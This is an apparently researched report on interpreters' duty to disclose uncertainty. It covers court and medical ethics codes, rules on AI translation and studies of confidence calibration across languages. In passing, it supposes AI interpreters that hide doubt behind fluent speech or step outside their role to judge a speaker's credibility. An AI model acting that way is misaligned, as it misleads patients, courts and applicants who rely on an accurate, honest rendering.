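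The witness repeats her answer, and the interpreter has now heard every word but still cannot tell who took the box. Under the manual, interpreters should keep an ambiguity if the other language allows it, since a lawyer may have made a question ambiguous on purpose. That is difficult in English here, because "someone took the cash box" suggests that the witness does not know who it was, and "they took it" suggests that the couple took it together.

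"He or she took the cash box" is no better. The manual warns against offering two versions of a word because the court may think the witness hesitated between them. This witness was sure, so the jury would mistake the interpreter's doubt for hers.

The interpreter tells the judge that the witness has used a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she", and spells it for the court reporter. The judge can question the witness directly, have the lawyer do it, or let the interpreter ask. If the interpreter asks, she reports her question and the reply. The witness says the pronoun referred to the owner's wife. The interpreter then renders the original answer as "She took the cash box", and anyone who reads the transcript can see why the interpreter used "she".

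The EUAA guide differs slightly when a pronoun has no match in the other language. The interpreter makes an informed choice between "he" and "she" and tells the interviewer about it, and the interviewer decides how to proceed. This can be quicker, but if the interviewer doesn't follow up, a guess stays in the interview report.

Suppose the interpreter thought the context was clear and said "he". Ten minutes later, the witness mentions that *ó* was pregnant at the time. The interpreter should tell the judge at the first opportunity that the later testimony shows "he" should have been "she". The interpreter had no doubt when she made the error, so she could not have flagged it then. An AI interpreter would have to keep checking its earlier output against what people say later and announce a correction when the two conflict.

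A dialect that the interpreter can barely follow may be a bigger problem than the pronoun, because asking about one word after another will not produce reliable testimony. Under Canon 8, she has to tell the judge, who can look for another interpreter. Under the Model Code, it would have been better for her to refuse the case if she could have foreseen the difficulty.

### Interrupting without adding anything

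Canon 1 forbids explanation, yet most of these steps involve some. The codes resolve this conflict by keeping interpreters' own remarks separate from their renderings. Canon 7 of the Model Code lets interpreters speak up when they cannot understand or express something, need a repetition, have to correct themselves or doubt their competence. They must make it clear that they are speaking for themselves.

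Staying silent about a doubt would sometimes break Canon 1. An interpreter who guesses "he" when the witness did not specify a gender adds information to the testimony, and the only way to avoid this is to disclose the doubt.

Interpreters have only narrow permission to interrupt. The Judicial Council of California tells them to do nothing if the lawyer can clear up a point with a follow-up question. If a lawyer gets a date wrong, the interpreter repeats the wrong date. The EUAA guide likewise tells an interpreter who thinks the applicant is lying not to say so. Interpreters disclose doubts about their own rendering and leave others to judge the testimony. An AI interpreter built on a language model could easily break this rule, for instance by pointing out that a date conflicts with one the applicant gave earlier. This might seem helpful, but it would involve the interpreter in judging her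 credibility.

Canon 1 reflects the idea, often called the conduit view, that an interpreter carries messages between people and adds nothing of her own. EUAA's *Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* likewise describes interpreters as acting "as a mirror" between everyone involved. Health care allows a wider role. NCIHC's 2025 letter, *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare*, describes medical interpreters as "conduits, health literacy guardians, and cultural brokers". The draft revised standards would let them share useful information that nobody else will mention, such as how to get a repeat prescription.

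Both camps agree that an interpreter should admit when she did not understand, though they disagree about how much she should explain or help. The court codes are among the closest to the conduit view, and they also contain Canon 8. Someone who wants an AI interpreter to be a pure conduit therefore can't cite these codes to justify hiding its doubt.

### Do interpreters comply?

It is hard to tell how often interpreters follow these rules. An undisclosed guess sounds like any other sentence. In American courts the reporter generally records only the English, so readers of the transcript can't detect the guess later. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, and some of it comes from the codes.

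The Judicial Council of California tells interpreters not to guess, bluff or gloss over difficult terms. It also tells them not to feel pressured into choosing the first word they find in the dictionary, and not to worry that looking something up will make them seem unskilled. This advice suggests that interpreters do feel such pressure. The introduction to the Model Code says that courts often rely on bilingual people with no training in the role, and that many judges and lawyers do not know what an interpreter's responsibilities are. A bilingual clerk asked to interpret may not know that she is allowed to stop a judge.

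Some rules for asylum and refugee work may add to the pressure. EASO's *Guiding note on communication via interpreters* (2021), written for interviews with refugees awaiting resettlement, says that an interpreter must never interrupt a speaker unless a statement is very long or she does not understand a word. Those exceptions would cover most cases of doubt, but a nervous interpreter may mainly remember the rule against interrupting. The Home Office tells interpreters to interrupt the officer only to correct the interpreting, to clarify or to ask for a private conversation. It lists unauthorised conversations with claimants as an example of minor misconduct.

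The same list includes persistently refusing assignments. The Home Office tells interpreters to accept work only in languages and dialects in which they are fluent, and it may never have punished anyone for being honest about a dialect. But a freelancer who often turns down work for lack of fluency has reason to worry. The EUAA guide is clearer, calling it a sign of professionalism to refuse an assignment when the interpreter can't guarantee good quality.

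Training also matters, and it varies widely. Williamson's 2023 thesis on asylum interpreting in the UK describes public service interpreting there as highly deregulated, "nowhere more so than in the asylum context". NCIHC says that training and qualifications are uneven across the United States and that even professional interpreters leave things out. A duty to disclose doubt does not address omissions that interpreters fail to notice, which probably account for some of the clinically wrong renderings by qualified interpreters in Feinberg and colleagues' test.

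### Rare languages and relay interpreting

Courts know least about an interpreter's skill in the languages that few people interpret. The Judicial Council of California lists full interpreting exams in 12 languages, including Spanish, Korean and Khmer. Candidates in any other language take a written exam and speaking tests in English and that language. If no speaking test exists for that language, they take only the written exam and the English speaking test. The court may then have no test result for the interpreter's skill in that language, and it relies more heavily on her own account of her ability. Buyers of AI interpreters have the same difficulty with languages that lack test data.

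Hospitals and courts short of interpreters sometimes use a relay, in which one interpreter works between, say, the Mayan language Mam and Spanish, and another between Spanish and English. Greek asylum authorities may also use several interpreters in sequence when they can't find one who works directly from a rare language. Under the draft standards in NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, interpreters should know whom to notify when a patient needs a relay. If someone asks a Spanish interpreter to interpret for a speaker of Quechua or a Mayan language because Spanish is "close enough", the interpreter should say that the patient needs a qualified interpreter for their own language.

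It can be hard for a doctor to tell that a patient is being interpreted in the wrong language. A Mam speaker with some Spanish may answer "sí" to every question, and only the interpreter would have reason to suspect that she has not understood. An AI interpreter set to Spanish would probably translate each "sí" correctly as "yes". To match a careful human, it would also have to detect that Spanish was the wrong language for her.

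A relay also makes disclosure harder. If the Mam interpreter is unsure of a word, she has to tell the Spanish interpreter, who has to pass it on in English as the first interpreter's doubt. Either interpreter can drop that doubt or make it sound like the patient's own hesitation. The second interpreter can't check the original because she doesn't speak Mam. Cascade systems can lose uncertainty in much the same way.

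### Which reasons apply to a machine

The strongest reason for the duty is that listeners depend on the interpreter. The Judicial Council of California reminds interpreters that judges and juries rely entirely on the interpreted version when they decide whether to believe a witness, and that the interpreter may be the only bilingual person in the room. The same reason applies at least as strongly to an AI interpreter. A human interpreter who says nothing may still show doubt through a long pause or a puzzled look, but synthetic speech can sound just as smooth when the model rates two words as almost equally likely as when it strongly favors one.

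Machine interpreting, like human interpreting, needs a reliable record. When a court interpreter guesses without saying so, the guess becomes the witness's testimony. A machine's unmarked guess can similarly end up in a medical file, as interpreter errors did in Rabotin and colleagues' test of AI scribes. A machine could do better than a human here because it can store the original speech and mark doubtful passages as it interprets. A hospital would have to weigh the benefit of storing that speech against the patient's privacy.

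Canon 8 also depends on somebody being able to act on the disclosure. A judge can order a break or appoint another interpreter. A doctor treating a Khmu speaker at night may have nobody else to call, and a warning alone would leave her with the same system and less trust in it. The draft medical standards suggest making the warning useful by carrying on but asking more questions and confirming more of the answers.

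Court interpreters in California swear to "well and truly interpret", Washington can discipline interpreters who break its code, and the Home Office can remove them from its panel. These measures don't work on an AI system, because software cannot make a promise or fear losing its licence. But oaths and penalties only enforce the duty to disclose doubt, and people who rely on an interpretation need to know about the doubt even if no one has sworn an oath. The lack of such measures for AI is a reason to hold the supplier and the hospital responsible. Under Canon 2, a human interpreter describes her own training and experience. A similar rule for AI would require the supplier to publish the system's tested error rates in each language and dialect, and the hospital to check those rates for the languages and dialects its patients speak.

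Human interpreters may hide their uncertainty out of professional pride, which a machine does not have. But the company that sells the machine may also have a reason to design it not to disclose uncertainty, because customers may prefer a product that rarely interrupts.

Human interpreters and translation models differ most in how well they recognise the limits of their ability. Canon 8 relies on interpreters to do this, and a person who hears an unfamiliar word usually knows it is unfamiliar. A translation model may assign a high probability to a wrong sentence, so requiring it to report its uncertainty will protect listeners only if that uncertainty tends to be high when the translation is wrong.

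## What the law requires people to be told about AI translation

Court interpreters must say when they are unsure of a word. The main American, British and European rules on AI translation do not require the same of a machine. Most call for a human reviewer, a notice that AI was used, or a general warning, and some are only advice.

| Rule or guidance | What it calls for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US health care rule, critical or technical text | Review by a qualified human translator | Binding |
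| US health care regulators, other text | General warning | Recommended |
| Texas AI act | Use notice in health care | Binding |
| California AB 3030 | Use notice on AI messages that no human reviewed | Binding |
| California AB 1242 | Unreviewed AI would not count as a qualified interpreter | Bill, before the state Senate in May 2026 |
| Wisconsin AB 292/SB 295 | Courts could use AI in place of an interpreter | Bills, stalled in June 2025 |
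| EU AI Act | Use notice, with exceptions | Binding |
| NHS England framework | Local policy and risk assessment | National guidance |
| SAFE AI guidance | Use notice, known limits, choice of a human | Voluntary |

### Human review in American health care

The main federal rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The rule applies to virtually every hospital, clinic and insurer. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the online text of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The lawyer Nguyen (2026) points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*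 that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one of these conditions.

When the regulators published the rule in the Federal Register (2024) that May, they explained why they had not adopted two proposals from commenters. Some commenters wanted a human to check every machine translation. Some also wanted hospitals to tell patients when a machine had done the translating, because of its high error rates. One commenter cited a state health department's website, which had turned "the vaccine is not required" into Spanish for "the vaccine is not necessary". The regulators agreed that machine translation still had significant potential for error, but they thought the rule struck the right balance between convenience and the importance of medical communication.

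A patient may therefore never learn that a machine drafted her discharge instructions. This does her little harm if a translator reviewed them carefully. But if the hospital skipped the review, she has no obvious way to find out, so she can hardly complain about the breach. A notice that the hospital had used machine translation would at least give her a reason to ask who had checked the text.

### A warning when little is at stake

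Where machine translation does not need human review, the regulators did recommend a general warning to patients that it may contain errors. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter the HHS Office for Civil Rights sent that December, repeats this advice and states that it does not bind the public.

The official advice thus asks for a warning on low-stakes translations but does not accept one as enough for high-stakes ones. A hospital can put a warning on machine-translated parking directions, but a consent form needs a translator. Foley likewise writes in *Embracing AI in Regulated Industries Without Compromising Meaningful Access* that disclaimers about accuracy do not satisfy Section 1557 for vital medical documents. This makes sense because a reviewer can replace a wrong word, while a warning leaves the patient to find it.

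The arrangement works less well in an emergency. The regulators accept that a paramedic may have to use machine translation while someone looks for a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. But the regulators recommend a warning only for translations that never need review, so they do not ask the paramedic to give one. Suppose a man with chest pain answers a question about blood thinners through an app. The stakes are high and nobody can check his answer before the paramedic acts on it, yet she has no official advice to tell him that the app may be wrong. The later check is also possible only if somebody kept the conversation, which the paragraph on machine translation does not require.

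### Does the rule cover speech?

The rule defines machine translation as automated translation that is "text based and provides instant translations between various languages". The December letter uses the same definition and mostly discusses documents. A hospital might therefore conclude that the review requirement does not apply to a tablet that translates aloud.

In their explanation, however, the regulators describe the definition as covering speech as well as writing. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) also include speech in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the National Health Law Program. The 2022 draft was clearer. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, it mentioned an option for audio input or output.

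The term "text based" fits a cascade fairly well, because the middle step translates one text into another. A supplier whose single model turns audio directly into audio could argue that its product is not text based. It would be strange for a patient's protection to depend on the software's design, and the regulators evidently did not intend this. But their explanation is not part of the regulation, and a court might read the definition more narrowly.

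The hospital would gain little from winning that argument. It must still offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one, defined as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interprets accurately and follows generally accepted interpreter ethics. Nguyen thinks the federal rules don't clearly include or exclude AI. But according to the December letter, people don't qualify just by claiming to be proficient, and by that standard a supplier's list of supported languages wouldn't be enough to qualify an AI interpreter either.

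Patients may also decline language help, although a hospital must not pressure them to. Suppose a Khmu speaker can wait three hours for a telephone interpreter or use a translation tablet now. If she chooses the tablet, the duty to review critical translations still applies, but nobody can review speech before she hears it. To choose well, she needs to know how accurate the tablet is in Khmu, but the rule does not specify what the hospital must tell her about that.

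### Whether the federal rule still stands

The paragraph on machine translation was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, and LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that the health department will not enforce those parts. They concern gender identity, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) also explains, and do not cover translation. The December letter matters less because it was never binding and the regulators had already given the same advice when they published the rule.

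Enforcement has become less certain. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The health department's regulations under it also covered disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than others, whether or not the harm was intended. The department stopped using that standard in 2026, as KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

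A patient who complains that a hospital skipped a required review should not need that concept, because the Section 1557 rule imposes the review directly. It would matter more to a Somali speaker who complained that the hospital's AI interpreter worked well in Spanish but badly in Somali. The change probably makes her complaint harder to pursue, because the difference may be unintentional. Speakers of low-resource languages are the most likely to have such a complaint.

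### State laws and bills

According to Nguyen, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act requires disclosure when AI plays a part in health care services or treatment. California's AB 3030 requires AI-generated messages to patients to carry a disclaimer saying that AI generated them, unless a health care provider has reviewed them. The law does not require anyone to do this review. The exemption is reasonable for a letter in English, but it offers little protection if the provider can't read the translation.

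These laws give patients information that the federal rule does not, but the same notice can appear on translations with very different risks of error. "AI translated this message" would be true of both the Spanish translations in the Seattle study, which were mostly sound, and the Somali ones, which were mostly faulty. A parent would need to know the error rate for her language to decide whether to rely on the text or ask for a human translator.

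California's AB 1242 would go further by excluding AI without human review from the definitions of "qualified interpreter", "qualified translator" and "translation". The bill was pending in the state Senate when Nguyen wrote in May 2026. It would settle for California the question the federal definition leaves open, and a hospital could not avoid the exclusion by adding a notice.

Wisconsin legislators proposed two bills, AB 292 and SB 295, that would have let courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to a qualified interpreter". The American Translators Association reported that by 23 June 2025 the bills had stalled in committee and a new bill with broader wording was forthcoming. The text the association quotes does not require anyone to tell the judge when a translation is doubtful, although a human interpreter would be expected to do so.

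The association has an obvious interest in keeping courts from replacing its members. But it also quotes the National Center for State Courts, which does not represent interpreters and advises against replacing them with AI for live interpreting in court proceedings. Some courts already use AI tablets outside the courtroom for questions such as which form to file for a name change. Even there, misunderstandings can arise when people explain their circumstances. Cristina Llop, a legal expert quoted by Foley, reviewed AI-assisted conversations at legal aid centres and found that a translation could miss a detail such as "I never received the notice", leading staff to give advice that didn't fit the person's case. Both sides might know they were using AI and still wrongly believe they had understood each other.

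### The NHS framework

In England, the health service relies more on guidance to organisations than on notices to patients. NHS England acknowledges in its framework for community languages that staff already use AI translation apps widely, and it tells hospital trusts to use AI interpreting tools only under a clearly defined policy and a risk assessment. It also promises a national briefing that would recommend reliable tools, take account of differences in accuracy between languages, and explain when staff should use alternatives such as telephone interpreters.

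Language-specific advice would be more useful than a blanket instruction to be careful, because a trust could approve a tool for Polish and forbid it for Somali. But neither the framework's instructions to trusts nor its plan for the briefing includes telling patients that they are listening to a machine or that it might be wrong. Both protect patients only if their trust chooses tools well and its staff follow the policy.

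The framework also describes a case with little need for disclosure. General practices in Frimley used AI to translate appointment reminders into six languages, including Nepali and Punjabi, and bilingual NHS staff checked the translations. The practices reported fewer missed appointments.

### Asylum and immigration

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers transparency and migration, and its duties take effect in stages. Article 50 requires suppliers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is one, unless that is obvious. This is a use notice with a large exception. A talking tablet on an official's desk may be obvious enough to need no notice, but a natural-sounding voice on the phone probably isn't.

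The Act places heavier duties on those who supply or use systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications, for example by assessing whether evidence is reliable. The supplier must give the authority instructions that state the system's accuracy, and the authority must tell applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them. But the Act exempts systems that only prepare material for an assessment, and its introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example.

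The Dutch tablet questionnaires might qualify for that exemption. Interpreting the main interview would be harder to describe as preparation, since an official may judge an applicant's credibility by the system's wording. Even when a system is high-risk, the accuracy figures go to the authority, and the applicant learns only that the authority is using the system, although she may be the only person who could recognise that her dialect is a problem for it.

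American immigration rules require anyone who translates a foreign-language document for filing with the immigration service to certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. A person who cannot read Pashto cannot honestly certify an app's translation of a Pashto document. However, the translator does not have to say whether software produced the draft, and the certificate does not cover an applicant's spoken answers when a device translates them for an officer.

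Federal support for language access has meanwhile weakened. On 14 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance for organisations it funds, as AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) records. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal Title VI, and the National Immigration Law Center's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) makes a similar point about earlier Justice Department guidance. But organisations now have less official advice on what the law requires when they have no interpreter.

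### Voluntary standards

The guidance written most directly for AI interpreters comes from the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024), a group of interpreting companies, professional bodies and other interested parties. The group announced it in summer 2024 after surveys and public consultation. Foley, who contributed to the task force, lists a right to know when AI is interpreting and a right to request a qualified human instead. Organisations should also disclose the system's known limitations, which could include its error rate in each language.

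Foley gives the example of a Minnesota kiosk where Hmong speakers could renew a driving licence. A notice told them that qualified interpreters could help with more complex questions. This is better than a notice that only says the kiosk uses AI, because it tells people they can turn to an interpreter when the machine is not good enough.

The SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), a presentation of the group's work, advises using a human interpreter whenever a conversation is not low-risk. It also reports a survey of 2,543 people, only 8% of whom agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none. That figure may not reflect what patients want, because the survey included people who provide or book interpreting, and on one of its main questions they far outnumbered the 243 end-users who answered. When asked what mattered in deciding whether to use automated interpreting,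 82% chose the accuracy required, but only 53% chose the availability of training data for the language.

The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) has since turned its principles into checklists for buyers. The checklists cover how to score the risk of a use, when to hand over to a human, and how to require a pilot and human backup in a contract. The task force planned a second part on performance measures and user interface controls, where a requirement to disclose uncertainty would fit most naturally.

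Another proposal is to mark a translation "unverified translation" if no professional has verified it. When Foley wrote, the committee responsible for an American translation standard was considering the idea. Because an excellent Spanish translation and a useless Dinka one would carry the same label if neither had been verified, readers could not use it to judge a translation's quality.

### No duty to flag an utterance

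None of these laws, bills or standards requires an utterance flag. The nearest thing is *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, a list of questions that Roat (2024) wrote for NCIHC. She says hospitals should ask suppliers how accurate the system is in each language, how it monitors itself, how it clears up unclear speech so that both sides know what it is doing, and how its "confidence scoring" compares with that for a human interpreter. A supplier could answer all of these questions and still sell a system that never marks a doubtful sentence.

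The federal health care rule indirectly requires human interpreters to do something like flag utterances they are unsure of. A qualified interpreter must follow accepted professional ethics, and the profession's standards include telling everyone when she has not understood. A supplier that wants its system to count as a qualified interpreter should have to show that the system does the same.

The same federal rule sets detailed technical standards for human interpreters who work by video. The picture must be sharp, large enough to show the interpreter's face, and free of lags and blur. The rule has no comparable standard for how an AI interpreter must indicate uncertainty. Such a standard would have to specify how closely the system's confidence must match its actual accuracy, and in which languages the supplier must test this.

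## What it means for confidence to be accurate, and how it differs across languages

An AI interpreter could estimate the probability that its translation of each sentence is correct, such as 95% or 60%. A hospital could then have it flag every sentence below 70%, or pass those sentences to a human interpreter. Either policy works only if the translations with low estimates are mostly wrong. Researchers test these confidence signals for three properties, and a signal can have one without the others.

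### Calibration, ranking and coverage

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the output is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated system gives 80% to 1,000 sentences, about 800 of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that was right, and average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

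$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of outputs, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of outputs in the bin that were correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

Ranking is the ability to give right outputs higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which has a simple meaning. Pick one right output and one wrong output at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence $c$, with a tie counting as half:

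$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5.

Coverage is the share of cases a system handles itself when it passes on those it is least sure of. A hospital would probably start from the error rate it can accept, $r^*$, and ask how much work the machine can do within it:

$$\text{coverage}(r^*) = \max\{\kappa : r(\kappa) \le r^*\}$$

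Here $r(\kappa)$ is the error rate among the most confident share $\kappa$ of the outputs.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two AI interpreters each translate 1,000 utterances and get 700 right. System A assigns 70% confidence to every translation. System B assigns 99% confidence to 600 translations, of which 588 are right, and 80% to the other 400, of which only 112 are right.

| | System A | System B |
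|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.214 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Coverage at a 5% error rate | 0% | 60% |

System A's calibration is perfect, because it gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. For B, the first group is off by one percentage point (99% against 98%) and the second by 52 (80% against 28%), so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.214. B's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of its 700 right outputs with each of its 300 wrong ones, which makes 210,000 pairs. The right output has the higher confidence in 169,344 of them, and the two tie in 39,312. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (169,344 + 19,656) / 210,000 = 0.90.

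A buyer who looked only at calibration would choose System A, but A gives every utterance the same 70% score. The hospital could therefore flag all of them or none, so the score is useful only as a general warning. System B's 80% group contains 288 of its 300 errors. If the hospital flags that group, 72% of the flags will mark a real error and only 12 errors will go unflagged.

B's numbers are misleading, but the supplier can correct them. It has bilingual graders check a sample, finds that utterances labelled "80%" are right 28% of the time and those labelled "99%" are right 98% of the time, and changes the labels to match. This rescaling brings the calibration error to zero but keeps the utterances in the same order, so the AUROC and the coverage do not change. Rescaling can't help A in the same way, because changing its single number does not separate its right utterances from its wrong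 ones.

Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Does System One Transfer?*, which tested Jev, a commercial model that picks an answer from a fixed list and returns a probability. Jev judged the sentiment or emotion of sentences in Indonesian regional languages such as Javanese and Buginese. The researchers had predicted in writing that its calibration error would be larger in these languages than in Indonesian. It wasn't, but Jev was worse at ranking its wrong answers below its right ones in all three datasets. The measure of ranking also gets worse when accuracy falls, so it may exaggerate the loss.

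### Sixteen African languages

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) measured all three properties in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option multiple-choice questions that professional translators translated from English. Most of the analysis covers seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

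Grimbly compared three confidence signals. The first was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. The second was a percentage the model stated when asked. The third was how many answers agreed out of ten sampled for the same question.

With the first signal, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. High-confidence answers in English were so much more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, while in the African languages the signal was only somewhat better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy in the African languages was also about half that in English, at 35% compared with 69%.

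To measure the practical effect of this, Grimbly used each model's error rate on all the English questions as a limit. The model could then answer questions in African languages, starting with those it was most confident about, for as long as its error rate stayed within that limit. On average, models could answer only 7.6% of these questions. The share was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most languages.

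Low accuracy explains part of this. Even if the models had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, they could have answered only 50.8% of the questions. The drop from 50.8% to 7.6% comes from poor ranking.

Grimbly then rescaled each model's confidence in each language, and the average calibration error in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. As with System B, rescaling made the confidence scores more accurate, but these models lacked B's good ranking, and coverage did not rise. A supplier could therefore advertise well-calibrated confidence in Hausa while its system still had to pass nearly every case to a human.

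These coverage figures overstate what would be possible in a clinic, for two reasons. The English error rate averaged 31%, which no clinic would accept for medication instructions, and a stricter limit can only reduce coverage. Grimbly also chose each cut-off using the correct answers, which nobody would have during a consultation. The other signals did no better. The stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.54 in the African languages, and agreement between samples gave zero coverage for the three models on which Grimbly checked it most thoroughly.

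### Weak confidence or hard questions?

It is less clear why the ranking is worse. Models rank their answers poorly on hard questions in any language, and a question that is easy in English may be hard for a model with poor Hausa. The models may be worse at estimating their own reliability in African languages, or everything in those languages may just be hard for them. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that differences in accuracy also distort comparisons between models, and that the model with better raw calibration often ranks worse after an adjustment for accuracy.

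To adjust for difficulty, Grimbly lowered English accuracy to the African-language level in two ways. When it kept only the hardest English questions, the 0.216 gap in AUROC almost disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC was 0.54, lower than the African-language average. When it instead removed correct English answers at random, the gap remained. This suggests that the first method closed the gap because of which questions it kept, rather than because it lowered accuracy.

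The second was to compare questions of equal difficulty. Grimbly scored each question by how many of about 5,200 other models got the English version wrong, sorted the questions into ten groups by score, and compared the languages within each group. This time 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and the weight given to each group.

The second result could mean that confidence itself is weaker in African languages, or that the English score failed to capture some of the difficulty in those languages. Grimbly points out that items matched for difficulty in English may not be equally difficult in Hausa. Even among the easiest four groups, accuracy in the African languages was about 50 points lower. Grimbly concludes that the data cannot separate the two explanations.

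A patient who depends on such a signal today is poorly protected under either explanation, but the two explanations lead to different expectations of better models. If difficulty is the cause, a model that learns more Hausa should also become better at ranking its Hausa errors. Some of the results support this, since AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve in English and in the African languages. But greater size alone did little for the African languages. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, so the gap in ranking grew.

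### Two patterns across more than 100 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one in 15 languages and the other in 122 language varieties. All eight ranked their answers better in English than in other languages on average, and seven were also better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in all languages.

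The models erred in different directions. LLaMA3, trained mainly for English, had a calibration error of 0.05 in English and an average of 0.23 in other languages, where it tended to be underconfident. Aya, built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. On the 15-language test, its average confidence was 77%, but it got only 49% of the questions right.

In an interpreter, these patterns would cause opposite problems. If a hospital flagged every sentence with confidence below 60%, a system like LLaMA3 would interrupt a patient over many correct translations, while one like Aya would leave many wrong ones unflagged. The hospital could not tell which kind of system it had by testing it in English.

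LLaMA3's results in Yorùbá show how misleading a good calibration score can be. Its calibration error there was 0.08, the second lowest of the 15 languages, after English. But it got only 27% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%, and its AUROC was 0.58. Its confidence was suitably low but, much like System A's, was almost no help in telling which answers to trust.

More training data in more languages seems to help calibration. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages, and its successor Qwen3's covered 119. The difference in calibration error between English and the other languages was 0.055 for Qwen2.5 and 0.016 for Qwen3. The difference in AUROC did not shrink (0.08 and 0.09). These results come from only one pair of models, but they are a reason to ask suppliers for both figures.

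### Confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities that people read as confidence. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output step to every earlier layer and recorded how much probability each assigned to the model's final answer. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best at earlier layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse.

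Their explanation is that a model's middle layers represent meaning in a way that many languages share, while its last layers adapt to producing English, but they did not test this directly. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) also found that lower-resource languages had worse calibration at the last layer and confidence that fluctuated more from layer to layer.

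Zhou and colleagues used this finding to develop a method. For each language, they used sample questions to find the layers that were better calibrated than the last one, then averaged those layers' probabilities. This cut LLaMA3's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Averaging layers can raise the AUROC because it can change how answers are ordered by confidence, which rescaling cannot do. In a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79. With Aya, calibration improved but the AUROC stayed at 0.68.

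The method requires sample questions with known answers in every language and access to the model's internals. A hospital that rents a commercial interpreter has no such access, so the supplier would have to apply the method. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test whether people make better decisions with the improved confidence numbers.

### One threshold for every language

The simplest policy for a hospital is to use one confidence threshold for all patients. Two studies from late 2026 tested this policy on newer systems, which pick from fixed options and return a probability for each option.

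*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. Software accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed it to a person. One request asked for the time. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna identified this request correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

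gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests without deferring, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. At most 8% of the answers it accepted were wrong in any language. Speakers of low-resource languages got only slightly more wrong answers but many more deferrals, many of them needless. In 32% of all Swahili requests, the system had the right answer but deferred anyway, compared with 22% in English. Its calibration error did not differ detectably between English and any other language, so a buyer who checked only calibration would have missed the extra deferrals.

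In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models in 14 languages and found both more errors and more deferral outside English. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. At a confidence threshold where 95% of accepted answers were right in English, only 90% were right in Tamil, which is double the error rate. Reaching 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English.

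The task partly determines which of the two problems appears. When Yao and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna whether one sentence followed from another, up to 29% of its accepted answers were wrong, with the highest error rate in Urdu. Du and colleagues likewise found that the models could still identify a text's topic in other languages but were less accurate at judging what it implied. Interpreting depends on such implications, as in "every morning even if you don't have a headache".

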